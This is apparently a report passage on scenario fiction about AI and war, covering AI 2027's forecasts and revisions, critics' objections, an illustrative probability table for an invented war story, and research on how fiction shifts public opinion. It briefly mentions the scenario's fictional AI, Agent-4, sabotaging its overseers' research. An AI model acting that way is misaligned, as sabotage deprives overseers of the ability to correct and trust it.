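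But inventing thirty routes doesn't show that each deserves a probability of 1 per cent, and a long list can itself raise people's estimates. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had natural causes at 58 per cent. When the students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 per cent.

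If experts find no impossible step in a story, that single story can show one way its ending could come about and what that would require. It can't show how likely the ending is, because that depends on all the other ways events could unfold, including those in which nothing happens.

In a 2007 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called a related mistake "generalization from fictional evidence". He had noticed that people discussing AI brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* almost as if they were historical cases. Few believed the films would come true, but people still reasoned from an example that a screenwriter had picked because it was exciting. Yudkowsky added that stories don't use probability distributions. An analyst can write that an invasion would probably come from the north, but a novelist has to choose one place for the fleet to land. The warning applies equally to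 reassuring fiction, because reading ten thrillers in which the hero stops the launch teaches a reader nothing about how often launches are stopped.

### What the writers of *AI 2027* said it was

In Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo argues that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. He thinks his team's scenario, *AI 2027*, is different because its writers were trying to predict what would happen. Its opening calls the scenario a "best guess" and one of many possible futures. It also calls the task impossible, like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

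The order in which a scenario was written is a fair test of whether it is a forecast or a story. Mike Pearl, a journalist who published a book of hypothetical scenarios, says in Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* that speculative writers start from an apocalyptic ending and work backwards. Kokotajlo's team says it worked forwards, one period at a time, without aiming at any ending, and stopped to run wargames when it reached the stranger parts of 2027. This is how it arrived at the race ending. It wrote the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome, so that ending deserves less weight as a prediction.

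The details also vary in how well they are supported. Trends in computing power and test scores back up much of the story up to 2026, but the politics rests on much less evidence. An early draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law, and the team changed it when that didn't happen. Kokotajlo told Sun that they picked their best guess for the 2028 presidential election and that nobody should read much into it. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the whole text to make it more engaging, and readers of the finished scenario can't tell the researched numbers from the guesses.

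Kokotajlo acknowledged to Sun that every added claim makes a scenario less likely, and that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small". He expects events to resemble the story only broadly. His co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a specific hypothesis can be worth spelling out even when it is unlikely.

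The scenario does include a note on how wrong its timing could be. During 2027, its AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything, but according to the note, this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. A year of plot could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Readers can easily forget that range because the story assigns events to particular months.

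### The moving date

The year in the title has caused much of the confusion. The single most likely year for an event (the mode) can be far from the date by which a forecaster thinks it is as likely as not to have happened (the median). Someone might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event probably won't happen before 2030.

According to AXRP, the scenario's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. He recalled that figure in a comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which he leads, and put Lifland's median at 2030 or 2032.

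In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. Some of that delay was a real change in the forecast, but some came from comparing the year in the story with a median forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objected that articles about the change contained substantial errors.

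By spring the dates were moving earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. From METR's figures, they calculated that AI had raised the pace of AI progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. On that measure, reality was five months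 ahead of their own scenario.

In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The miss suggests that they weren't inflating their forecasts, but also that nobody can forecast this process well enough to assign a story's events to particular months.

Others who have read the same evidence are less certain about 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that many premises behind the community's alarm remain contested, and that most of its members still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

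In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario projected, and that the gap is growing. But sceptics' recent forecasts haven't been reliable either. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that experts, the public and especially superforecasters had underestimated progress, while leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

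### Fiction, fan fiction or forecast

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, treated the late-2025 revision as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeated his earlier verdict that the scenario was "a work of fiction, not a work of science". According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry because he felt he had been deceived.

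Krishnan's complaint, as Marcus reports it, is understandable from someone who saw a year in a title and later heard that the authors expected a different one. It is less fair to authors whose median forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario. The postponement also lasted only a year, so an official who stopped preparing in November 2025 would have had to start again in November 2026.

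Marcus's argument about probability has held up better. He thought there was only a very small chance that the future would go exactly as the scenario describes, and Kokotajlo agrees. They disagree about how many other paths lead to a similar outcome, and neither the scenario nor Marcus's criticism can settle that.

Marcus also calls such material practically marketing for AI companies, which want investors to think that human-level AI is near. Kokotajlo told Sun that he worries about companies putting the scenario in their pitches. But he thinks they would find another justification without it, and that public awareness is worth the risk.

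The linguist Emily Bender (2025) raises a different objection in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*. Fan fiction writers borrow a world their readers already know instead of building one. In her view, the scenario borrows its world from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Rationalist movement, and makes sense only to readers who already accept that world's logic. She objects to passing fan fiction off as science or policy advice, not to fan fiction itself.

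Her word "disguised" is too strong for a scenario whose first lines describe it as a guess and link to its research. But her point about borrowed worlds is useful to an editor. Readers outside the group may balk at a step that insiders take for granted, such as an AI developing aims of its own. If a draft gives a page to chip supplies and a sentence to that step, its writers probably checked the draft only with people who agreed with them.

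### What a dated story lets people check

Kokotajlo replies to such criticism that a concrete, dated story lets other people catch its mistakes. When two people each write a scenario, he told Sun, they can find where the stories diverge and work out when they will know who was right. A writer also discovers assumptions that would have stayed hidden. During one of the team's wargames, somebody proposed using advanced AI to build a reliable lie detector, which Kokotajlo says the team hadn't been thinking about at all. Leaders could use it to check whether the other side was keeping a treaty. In the game, a president also used it to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

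Lifland and Kokotajlo have also graded their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, or 75 per cent when averaged across individual predictions instead of categories. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70 to 90 per cent and listed some misses. The chapter "China Wakes Up" has China merge its AI companies' research by mid-2026, but this hadn't visibly happened. AI companies were less secure than the scenario assumed. The worst numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

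Few novelists or think tanks publish grades for their own predictions, as these authors do. But the authors chose what to grade and how to average it, and the grades so far cover the part of the story that they always considered better grounded. Good grades for 2025 and 2026 are some evidence about the speed of AI progress, but hardly any that Agent-4 will sabotage its overseers' research.

### Ways of marking uncertainty

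Giving a story two endings reminds readers that people still have choices. In *AI 2027*, though, both endings follow the same events up to the committee's vote, including the rapid acceleration that many critics doubt. Readers may also assume that the two endings are equally likely.

**Several scenarios from one framework** can convey that doubt. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), builds five scenarios from two main questions: whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or gradually, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings, so no reader can believe all ten. But CFG chose the scenarios partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking, and showing them as five equal cards on a web page doesn't mean they are equally likely. Good alternatives are also hard to get. Kokotajlo wanted a tree of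 scenarios, but his team's contest for new ones drew about 15 entries, and he thought most of them were poor.

A list of assumptions helps a sceptical reader most, especially when it comes before the story. CFG lists its assumptions before its "Plateau" scenario: AI capabilities hit a hard ceiling, agents struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and investment dries up. Someone reading it in late 2026 can compare the assumed ceiling with METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, and quickly set the scenario aside.

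Stating probabilities is the only method that tells readers how likely a story's ending is, but readers have to see them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone they had a year or two left. Kokotajlo answered that the team had published probability distributions spread over several years. The commenter replied that many people had taken "2027" as a confident claim and suggested putting a forecast tracker on the front page, which is good advice for any story with a year in its title.

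Numbers convey probability better than words like "likely". David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people reading climate reports took such words to mean something much closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. Asking about frequencies may help too. Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts when they were asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. In a note, a writer could therefore ask readers to imagine 100 worlds that begin like the story, and tell them how many would end like it.

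**A plain disclaimer** is easy to add but is probably the least effective safeguard. Pearl told readers of his book not to base decisions on it, but he writes in Gizmodo that people still tell him he scared them, and some ask him for advice. He also mentions "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a story by the investment firm Citrini Research about white-collar unemployment. It stated at the top that it was a scenario and not a prediction, but it still caused share prices to dip.

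This evidence is thin. Readers who understood Pearl's disclaimer had no reason to write to him, and an investor might sell shares after reading a story that only raised their estimate of a risk from 1 per cent to 3. Kokotajlo has the impression that most readers don't mistake his scenario for a certainty, yet in November 2025 his team added a note to the top of it "to prevent misunderstandings". A commissioner could learn more at little cost by giving 300 people the same story, each with either a disclaimer, a list of assumptions or a page of probabilities, and asking them how likely they think the ending is.

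### A sample page of notes

Suppose the defence ministry's author writes a sequel to the satellite story, called *The Old Report*, set in 2032 during a war between NATO and Russia. This time the major never finds the report, the attack on the satellite goes ahead, and Russia's leaders take it for the start of a nuclear strike. The author puts the following notes before the first page, with figures invented here for illustration. The last column lists evidence that would show the estimate was bad, because a 5 per cent forecast isn't wrong just because nothing happens.

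**Notes to *The Old Report*, December 2026**

This story shows one way a conventional attack could look like a nuclear one, but not the most likely way. Each percentage assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

| Step | Chance | What would prove the estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| NATO planners use AI to draft target lists by 2032 | 85% | The largest members ban it, or still draft lists by hand in 2030 |
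| NATO and Russia fight for more than two days before 2035 | 5% | Too high if both sides pull troops back from the border; too low if they exchange fire and keep reinforcing |
| The AI lists a satellite that also carries missile warnings, and leaves that out | 20% | In 50 exercises, it makes this mistake fewer than 4 times or more than 16 |
| Nobody notices before the attack | 30% | Staff miss fewer than a tenth, or more than half, of the errors that examiners plant |
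| The attack disables the satellite | 50% | Operators show that they can restore service within minutes |
| Russia's leaders take it for the start of a nuclear strike | 20% | Specialists playing Russia in wargames nearly always recognise a limited attack, or hardly ever do |

*The whole story:* about 1 chance in 4,000. If the war happens and planners are using the AI, about 6 in 1,000.

Such a war has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the same ending, by any route. This estimate is a judgement, and the story is not evidence for it.

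*Weakest figure:* the last row. Players in a wargame know that nobody is about to kill them.

*Made up for the plot:* the major, the eleven-minute deadline and the name of the satellite. Changing them would not affect any figure above.

*Next revision:* December 2027. The old figures will stay on the page beside the new ones.

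## Measuring what such stories do to public opinion

Researchers have surveyed audiences of films about nuclear war since the early 1970s to learn how such works affect people's opinions, and in 2026 several teams ran experiments with texts about cyberattack, AI and climate change. None of the studies below tested *AI 2027*, *2034* or any other novel or scenario about great-power war, so applying their results to those works requires some allowance for the differences.

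### How a story might change a mind

Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs or attitudes that comes from following a story. The best-known explanation is transportation, a reader's absorption in the story, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. A reader picturing a destroyer on fire has less attention left for arguing with the author. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a child at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs more consistent with the story, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. That fits the theory, but people who already held those beliefs may have found the story more absorbing.

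In *Nightwatch*, a dissertation about a television drama, Kim (2020) also examines other explanations. Readers may identify with a character and start to share her goals. In *2034*, that could make a nuclear strike feel reasonable for a few pages, presumably unintentionally. Readers also judge whether events could really happen, and a false detail gives them a reason to reject the rest. A story may also reduce psychological distance, the sense that a danger is far off in time or place, unlikely, or somebody else's problem. For example, a war over Taiwan may seem less remote to someone in Ohio if a character who lives there can't afford petrol because of it.

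In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Dillard published a meta-analysis of dozens of experiments to estimate how much stories change people on average. Exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it, 0.19 with attitudes, 0.17 with intentions and 0.23 with behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The figure for behaviour comes from only five studies.

Most experiments instead report d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of people's answers). For groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so the figure for attitudes becomes a gap of about 0.39 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is a little more than half a point. The average reader would agree with the story more strongly than about 65 per cent of non-readers do.

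That would be a large effect for a few hours' reading. But the figure is an average across many subjects, and it is probably too high for stories about war, because many people settled their views on defence and nuclear weapons along with the rest of their politics.

### *The Day After* and its publicity

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, after weeks of argument about it in the press. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, got hold of advance copies and organised viewing parties. Supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that the film would frighten the public into backing a freeze. In *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, Overpeck (2012) writes that the film had little effect on opinion about a freeze, although it drew many people into the debate. Support had little room to grow, because by 1982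 polls showed as many as eight in ten Americans in favour of a freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) made the most immediate measurement, in *Before and after the day after*. They telephoned random samples of Americans before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. The film didn't transform people's views on armaments or nuclear war. The researchers also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new antinuclear movement. The one surprise was that support rose for President Reagan, whose policies the film's admirers hoped it would discredit.

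The discussion programme that ABC showed after the film may be part of the reason. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes how the host, Ted Koppel, asked Secretary of State George Shultz whether ordinary citizens could do anything, and Shultz suggested that they support the president's policies. Viewers polled by telephone after the programme had seen both a fictional nuclear war and a calm official with a plan.

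Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. They asked how people felt about nuclear war and what they expected from it, whereas the opinion polls had concentrated on government policy. After the broadcast, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and had less desire to survive one and less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

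Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched, so Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the controversy around the film contributed to its effect. This could also explain why the telephone surveys found so little, since even the people who answered before the broadcast had been hearing about the film for weeks. Comparing their answers with those given later that evening could measure only what watching the film added to any effect the publicity had already had.

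The publicity explanation is plausible, but other causes could have had the same effect. Three weeks before the film, the astronomer Carl Sagan had described nuclear winter, the global cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war, in a newspaper supplement with about 80 million readers. Three days after the film, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva over new American missiles in Europe. Answering a long questionnaire about nuclear war may also keep people thinking about it for the next fortnight. Nobody can separate these causes without a similar group of Americans who had heard nothing about the film.

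Studies of the film also disagree. In Kim's review, several found no change in how likely people thought nuclear war was, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak found one. Some found that people's sense of personal influence stayed the same instead of falling. The studies agree more on viewers' beliefs about what the film depicted. Viewers became more pessimistic about supplies, survival and rebuilding after a nuclear war, and some learned a little, particularly those who were young or had less education. They talked more to friends and family about nuclear arms, but they didn't write to their representatives more often.

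The fall in people's confidence may matter more to a writer than the lack of a shift in their views on policy. Powell draws on Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman's 1986 analysis of surveys of American high-school seniors, which separated worry about nuclear war from despair over it and found the two unrelated. Students who worried often were more interested in government and more willing to take part in politics, while those who thought annihilation was likely were less so. Researchers who ask only how worried people are can't distinguish a story that gets people to act from one that convinces them there is no point.

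*Amerika*, a 1987 miniseries, shows the American Midwest ten years after a Soviet takeover, so it resembles *Ghost Fleet* more than *The Day After* does. Silvo Lenart and Kathleen McGraw followed a panel of people through its broadcast. Those who watched became less tolerant of communism and more supportive of American military strength, whatever their politics, and watching changed more attitudes than media coverage did. The increased support for military strength is consistent with the Chinese officer's reading of *Ghost Fleet* as an argument for an American build-up.

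### A false alarm and a biography

On 20 May 2018, CBS's political drama *Madam Secretary* ended its season with a nuclear false alarm. The president hears that Russia has launched an attack and orders a counterattack. He then learns that the warning was wrong, and the launch stops with seconds to spare. Afterward he makes the incident public, and the country changes its nuclear policy. Unlike *The Day After*, the episode shows viewers both the danger and a remedy.

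Kim surveyed regular viewers of the series before and after the episode. Of the 295 who completed both surveys, about 180 had watched the episode, and the rest served as a comparison group. The questions covered knowledge of nuclear issues, attitudes, behaviour and confidence in being able to make a difference. Kim also used a statistical method that sorted respondents by their pattern of answers into two groups, one more liberal, dovish and antinuclear, the other more conservative and hawkish. Watching the episode increased knowledge only in the first group.

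The conservative group responded to the story with more positive emotion but learned less from it. A producer who judged the episode by how much people enjoyed it would have missed this. Kim suggests that viewers may engage with the parts of a story that suit their beliefs and dismiss the rest. A simpler obstacle is that viewers weren't always reacting to the nuclear plot. Most of the 3,629 tweets in the study were about enjoying the programme and its characters, and outside experts and organisations provided much of the explanation of what the plot meant.

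The people in Kim's study chose whether to watch the episode, so those who saw it may already have differed from those who missed it. All of them also liked the series beforehand. The result is useful evidence about what fans learn, but weaker evidence about whether the same story would teach someone who had never heard of the series.

A study of *Oppenheimer*, the 2023 film about the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb, tried to account for self-selection statistically. In Italy, which hosts American nuclear weapons, researchers surveyed 1,003 people in April 2023, before the film opened, and a separate sample of 1,095 in September. In the second survey, 214 people had seen the film, 674 planned to and 207 had no plans to. Those who had seen it were 38 years old on average and 51 per cent had higher education, compared with 47 years and 27 per cent for those with no plans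 to see it. A simple comparison of the two groups' opinions would largely have reflected these differences in age and education.

The researchers therefore gave more weight to non-viewers who resembled the viewers, and also matched similar people with each other. They then predicted which people in the April survey would later see the film, and compared how the two groups' opinions had changed. The film did not increase support for withdrawing American weapons from Italy, or opposition to the spread or use of nuclear weapons. Viewers favoured arms control somewhat more, by 4 to 8 per cent on a seven-point scale.

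Even that result is fragile. When the researchers repeated the before-and-after comparison in 90 different ways, the increase was statistically significant in 51 of them. An unmeasured difference between viewers and non-viewers could erase the result by explaining only a few per cent of the remaining variation. In about a third of the checks, people who planned to see the film also differed on arms control from people who didn't plan to, although neither group had seen it. Either the method failed to remove the effect of self-selection, or the publicity had already influenced people who were interested in the film before they saw it.

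### Killer robots and dystopias

Self-selection is an even greater problem when researchers ask about a lifetime of watching films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, writing on the political science site Good Authority, describe a survey of 1,000 Americans in which they tested whether campaigners against autonomous weapons gain support by calling them "killer robots". The phrase made no significant difference. Half the sample answered questions about science-fiction films before giving their opinions, to bring the films to mind, and this had no effect on respondents overall either.

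People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was even stronger if they were asked about films first. The order of the questions was random, so the reminder probably had some effect on these fans. But the survey can't show that the films caused their opposition in the first place. Most people who explained their opposition gave moral or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

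People who watch more science fiction aren't always more afraid of technology. In a 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, those who watched more of it were more supportive of research into uploading human minds to computers, although television often shows this going horribly wrong. The association may depend on the audience, the technology or the particular stories, but researchers can't tell which from a survey that asks how often people watch "science fiction".

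Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who sees which story. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to the usual complaint about dystopias, they did not reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. Kenneth Mulligan and Philip Habel had earlier found that students assigned to watch *Wag the Dog*, a film in which a president's advisers fake a war, became more likely to believe in government conspiracies.

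Both results should worry anyone commissioning a story in which officials hide a runaway AI from the public. Readers might conclude that AI companies need outside inspection, or that nobody in government can be trusted to carry it out. A survey about support for inspection would detect only the first conclusion, so researchers should also ask about lessons the author didn't intend.

### Four experiments from 2026

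In the experiment closest to this report's subject, people imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting an ordinary day. It is one of two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in an imagined future. The system asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening and suggests the next few words whenever the writer pauses. In the other experiment, people imagined that cuts to American science funding had led to a 14-month wait to see a specialist.

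Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a story that experts had written on the same issue. The other used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The figures below show, in standard deviations, how far the people who wrote about their own lives differed from each group.

| | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
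|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against the experts' story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the experts' story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10, possibly chance | 0.67 |

Writing made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes about satellite security much more than about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people had a settled opinion about satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's politics predicted their views on it better. In the science experiment, attitudes hardly changed among people who already knew the subject fairly well. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two experiments used different questions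 to measure attitudes.

The satellite experiment has the most relevant result for novelists because its experts' story, a NATO workshop scenario about the everyday consequences of a cyberattack, is very close to useful fiction. Writing a personal story beat reading that scenario by 0.54 and beat unrelated writing by 0.67, so reading the scenario beat unrelated writing by only about 0.13. With some 300 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. On science funding, the experts' story did no better than unrelated writing. Yet both experts' stories made the risk feel about half a standard deviation closer, so readers evidently felt the danger without changing their minds much about what to do.

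The figure of 0.54 measures the advantage of spending about six minutes writing about yourself over reading somebody else's story, so citing it as the effect of fiction about cyberattack would be misleading. A novel might be more powerful than a short scenario because it is longer, but it can't adapt to each reader's job and commute.

In the experiments, people's sense that the issue mattered to their own lives predicted their attitudes better than their absorption in the story, known as transportation. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything at the same sitting, so they can't show that this sense of personal relevance caused the change. Still, a war novelist might do well to write less about the bridge of an aircraft carrier and more about disruptions to daily life, such as card readers failing in a supermarket.

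Too much detail has drawbacks, though. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others said that writing about their personal trouble distracted them from the policy. An author who moves a scene into the supermarket still has to show how the attack reached it and what might have prevented the attack.

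In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied warnings about AI more directly. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. They analysed the answers of 97 people in that group who had passed a reading test.

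After reading the packet, people thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. The team measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better for views on AI's effect on society, and about 37 times better for faith in safety testing. A large Bayes factor doesn't mean that opinions changed a lot. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's views about humans losing control of AI, the central fear in *AI 2027*.

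The packet contained articles and no fiction, so the result shows the effect of well-chosen warnings without a plot. The analysis compared the same people's answers before and after reading, minutes apart, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. The result is still sobering for anyone commissioning a novel, because if three articles can lower people's opinion of AI in under an hour, the novel has to do better to justify its cost.

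In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether a story does better than plain facts. They randomly assigned American parents to three groups. One read a factual report on two possible climates in 2050. Another read the same content in AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger living then. The third read letters that seemed to come from their own child, using the child's name and age. The main analysis covered 1,654 parents.

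Both kinds of letter increased concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies. Parents who read a letter were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, but this difference could be due to chance. Using the parent's own child made no clear difference. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, which was probably unintended.

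This experiment makes the right comparison for choosing between a story and a report, but it lost too many participants. The main analysis included only people who had opened both scenarios, which left 659 readers of the report but only 515 and 480 readers of the two letters. If the groups started out equal, about four-fifths of the report's readers remained, compared with roughly three-fifths of the letters' readers. Parents who kept reading an emotional letter may have been unusual. Most Americans had also already made up their minds on the subject, so a story about satellites or nuclear command might do better.

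### Why fiction can't take credit for the polls

Many Americans were worried about AI before *AI 2027*, a scenario with millions of readers, appeared, so concern in later polls can't simply be attributed to it. In a Monmouth University poll in early 2023, 55 per cent were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44 per cent in 2015. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Monmouth and Quinnipiac polls used different wording, so the gap between 55 and 73 per cent isn't a precise measure of change.

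The size of a story's audience also limits its effect on national opinion. Suppose three million American adults, a little over 1 per cent of the total, read *AI 2027*. Even if all of them went from unconcerned to concerned, the share of adults who are concerned would rise by only about one percentage point. But people who choose to spend an evening reading a scenario about AI are likely to have been concerned already.

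Publicity could increase a scenario's effect, as it may have for *The Day After*, because many more people hear about a scenario than read it. But between the scenario's publication and the September poll, people also used AI at work, heard company leaders call for a slowdown and read that AI models had broken into real companies' systems. Nobody can therefore tell from a national average how much of the change fiction caused.

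High existing concern about AI also limits how much a new story can raise it. If 73 per cent of the audience already agrees that AI might threaten human survival, a story can win agreement only from the other 27 per cent. The satellite experiment suggests choosing a subject on which people have few fixed views. Most Americans have heard that AI may be dangerous, but fewer have probably considered whether an AI planning tool should be allowed to choose targets that also serve nuclear forces.

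It is also unclear how long any effect lasts, because the 2026 experiments measured opinions in the same session as the reading. Effects often fade as people forget the text and hear other views, but the effects of fiction may sometimes grow. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that false claims in a story persuaded readers more two weeks later than immediately afterwards. Readers may remember a claim after forgetting that a novelist invented it. A lasting effect would be harmful if the story described the technology incorrectly.

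### A test of *AI 2027*

Suppose a foundation wants to know whether the race ending of *AI 2027* changes what Americans think. It should first choose one main outcome, such as support for a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Asking whether AI is dangerous would waste the test, because most people already say yes.

The researchers then assign people at random to one of three texts, each taking about 40 minutes to read:

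- **The story**, an abridged version of the scenario up to the end of the race.
- **A matched report**, with the same claims about AI research, chip supplies and rivalry with China, but no scenes, characters or invented company.
- **An unrelated story**, such as a thriller about an art theft.

Comparing the scenario with the art theft story shows whether the scenario changes opinions at all, and comparing it with the report shows whether telling the facts as a story adds anything. The second comparison should be the main one, since the foundation could have commissioned a report instead.

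Before assigning the texts, the researchers ask everyone which of the three they would choose to read. They can then check whether the scenario works on people who wouldn't have chosen it as well as on those who would. They mix the questions about AI with questions on other subjects, so that the study's purpose isn't obvious, and repeat them right after the reading and again four weeks later. They base the result on the four-week answers. To avoid the problem with the climate letters, they count everyone who answers in the group they were assigned to, even those who stopped reading early. They publish this plan before collecting data, so that they can't later pick the question with the most favorable results.

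The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no real effect. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect of size d, at 80 per cent. For an effect of 0.23, the formula gives 297 people in each group, close to the 300 that Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for with the same effect size, false-alarm rate and power.

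| Effect to detect (d) | Where a similar effect appeared | People in each group | Three groups | Recruits needed if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Own story against unrelated writing, science funding | 1,570 | 4,710 | 6,730 |
| 0.16 | Own story against experts' story, science funding | 610 | 1,840 | 2,630 |
| 0.39 | Average effect on attitudes in the meta-analysis | 103 | 310 | 440 |
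| 0.54 | Own story against experts' story, satellites | 54 | 160 | 230 |

The foundation should plan for an effect of 0.16 or smaller. A test with 54 people in each group would be cheap, but it would usually miss an effect of that size, and the result could be misread as evidence that fiction doesn't work. With only 100 officers in each group, the ministry's test of its satellite story could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger on an attitude scale.

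Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50. At that rate, 2,630 people would cost about $43,000, plus the follow-up survey and the recruitment company's fees. That is roughly a quarter of the average federal award to Singer and Cole's company. Even with that many participants, the estimate would be approximate. If the scenario's effect exceeded the report's by 0.16, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.05 to 0.27.

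The foundation should also decide in advance how to interpret the possible results. If the scenario and the report both shift opinion more than the art theft text does, and by the same amount, the facts caused the shift, and the foundation should next commission whichever kind of text more people will finish. If the two have equal effects on the first day but the scenario has a larger effect after four weeks, the story probably helped people remember.

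A story that wins support for an agreement by convincing readers that human extinction is certain by 2030 has failed as risk communication. The questionnaire should therefore measure more than support. It should also ask readers how likely they think the scenario's ending is, what would have to happen first, and which parts of the story are guesses.

An experiment with paid readers leaves out publicity and the pleasure of choosing a book. A publisher could instead test a novel on people who want to read it. Ryan's *Pacific Storm*, for example, isn't out yet. If 1,300 people signed up for an early copy, the publisher could send it immediately to a random half and to the rest two months later. Both groups would answer the same questions just before the second group got the book. Since both wanted the book and heard the same publicity, any difference larger than chance would come from having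 the novel.

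## Tracing what such stories do to policy-makers

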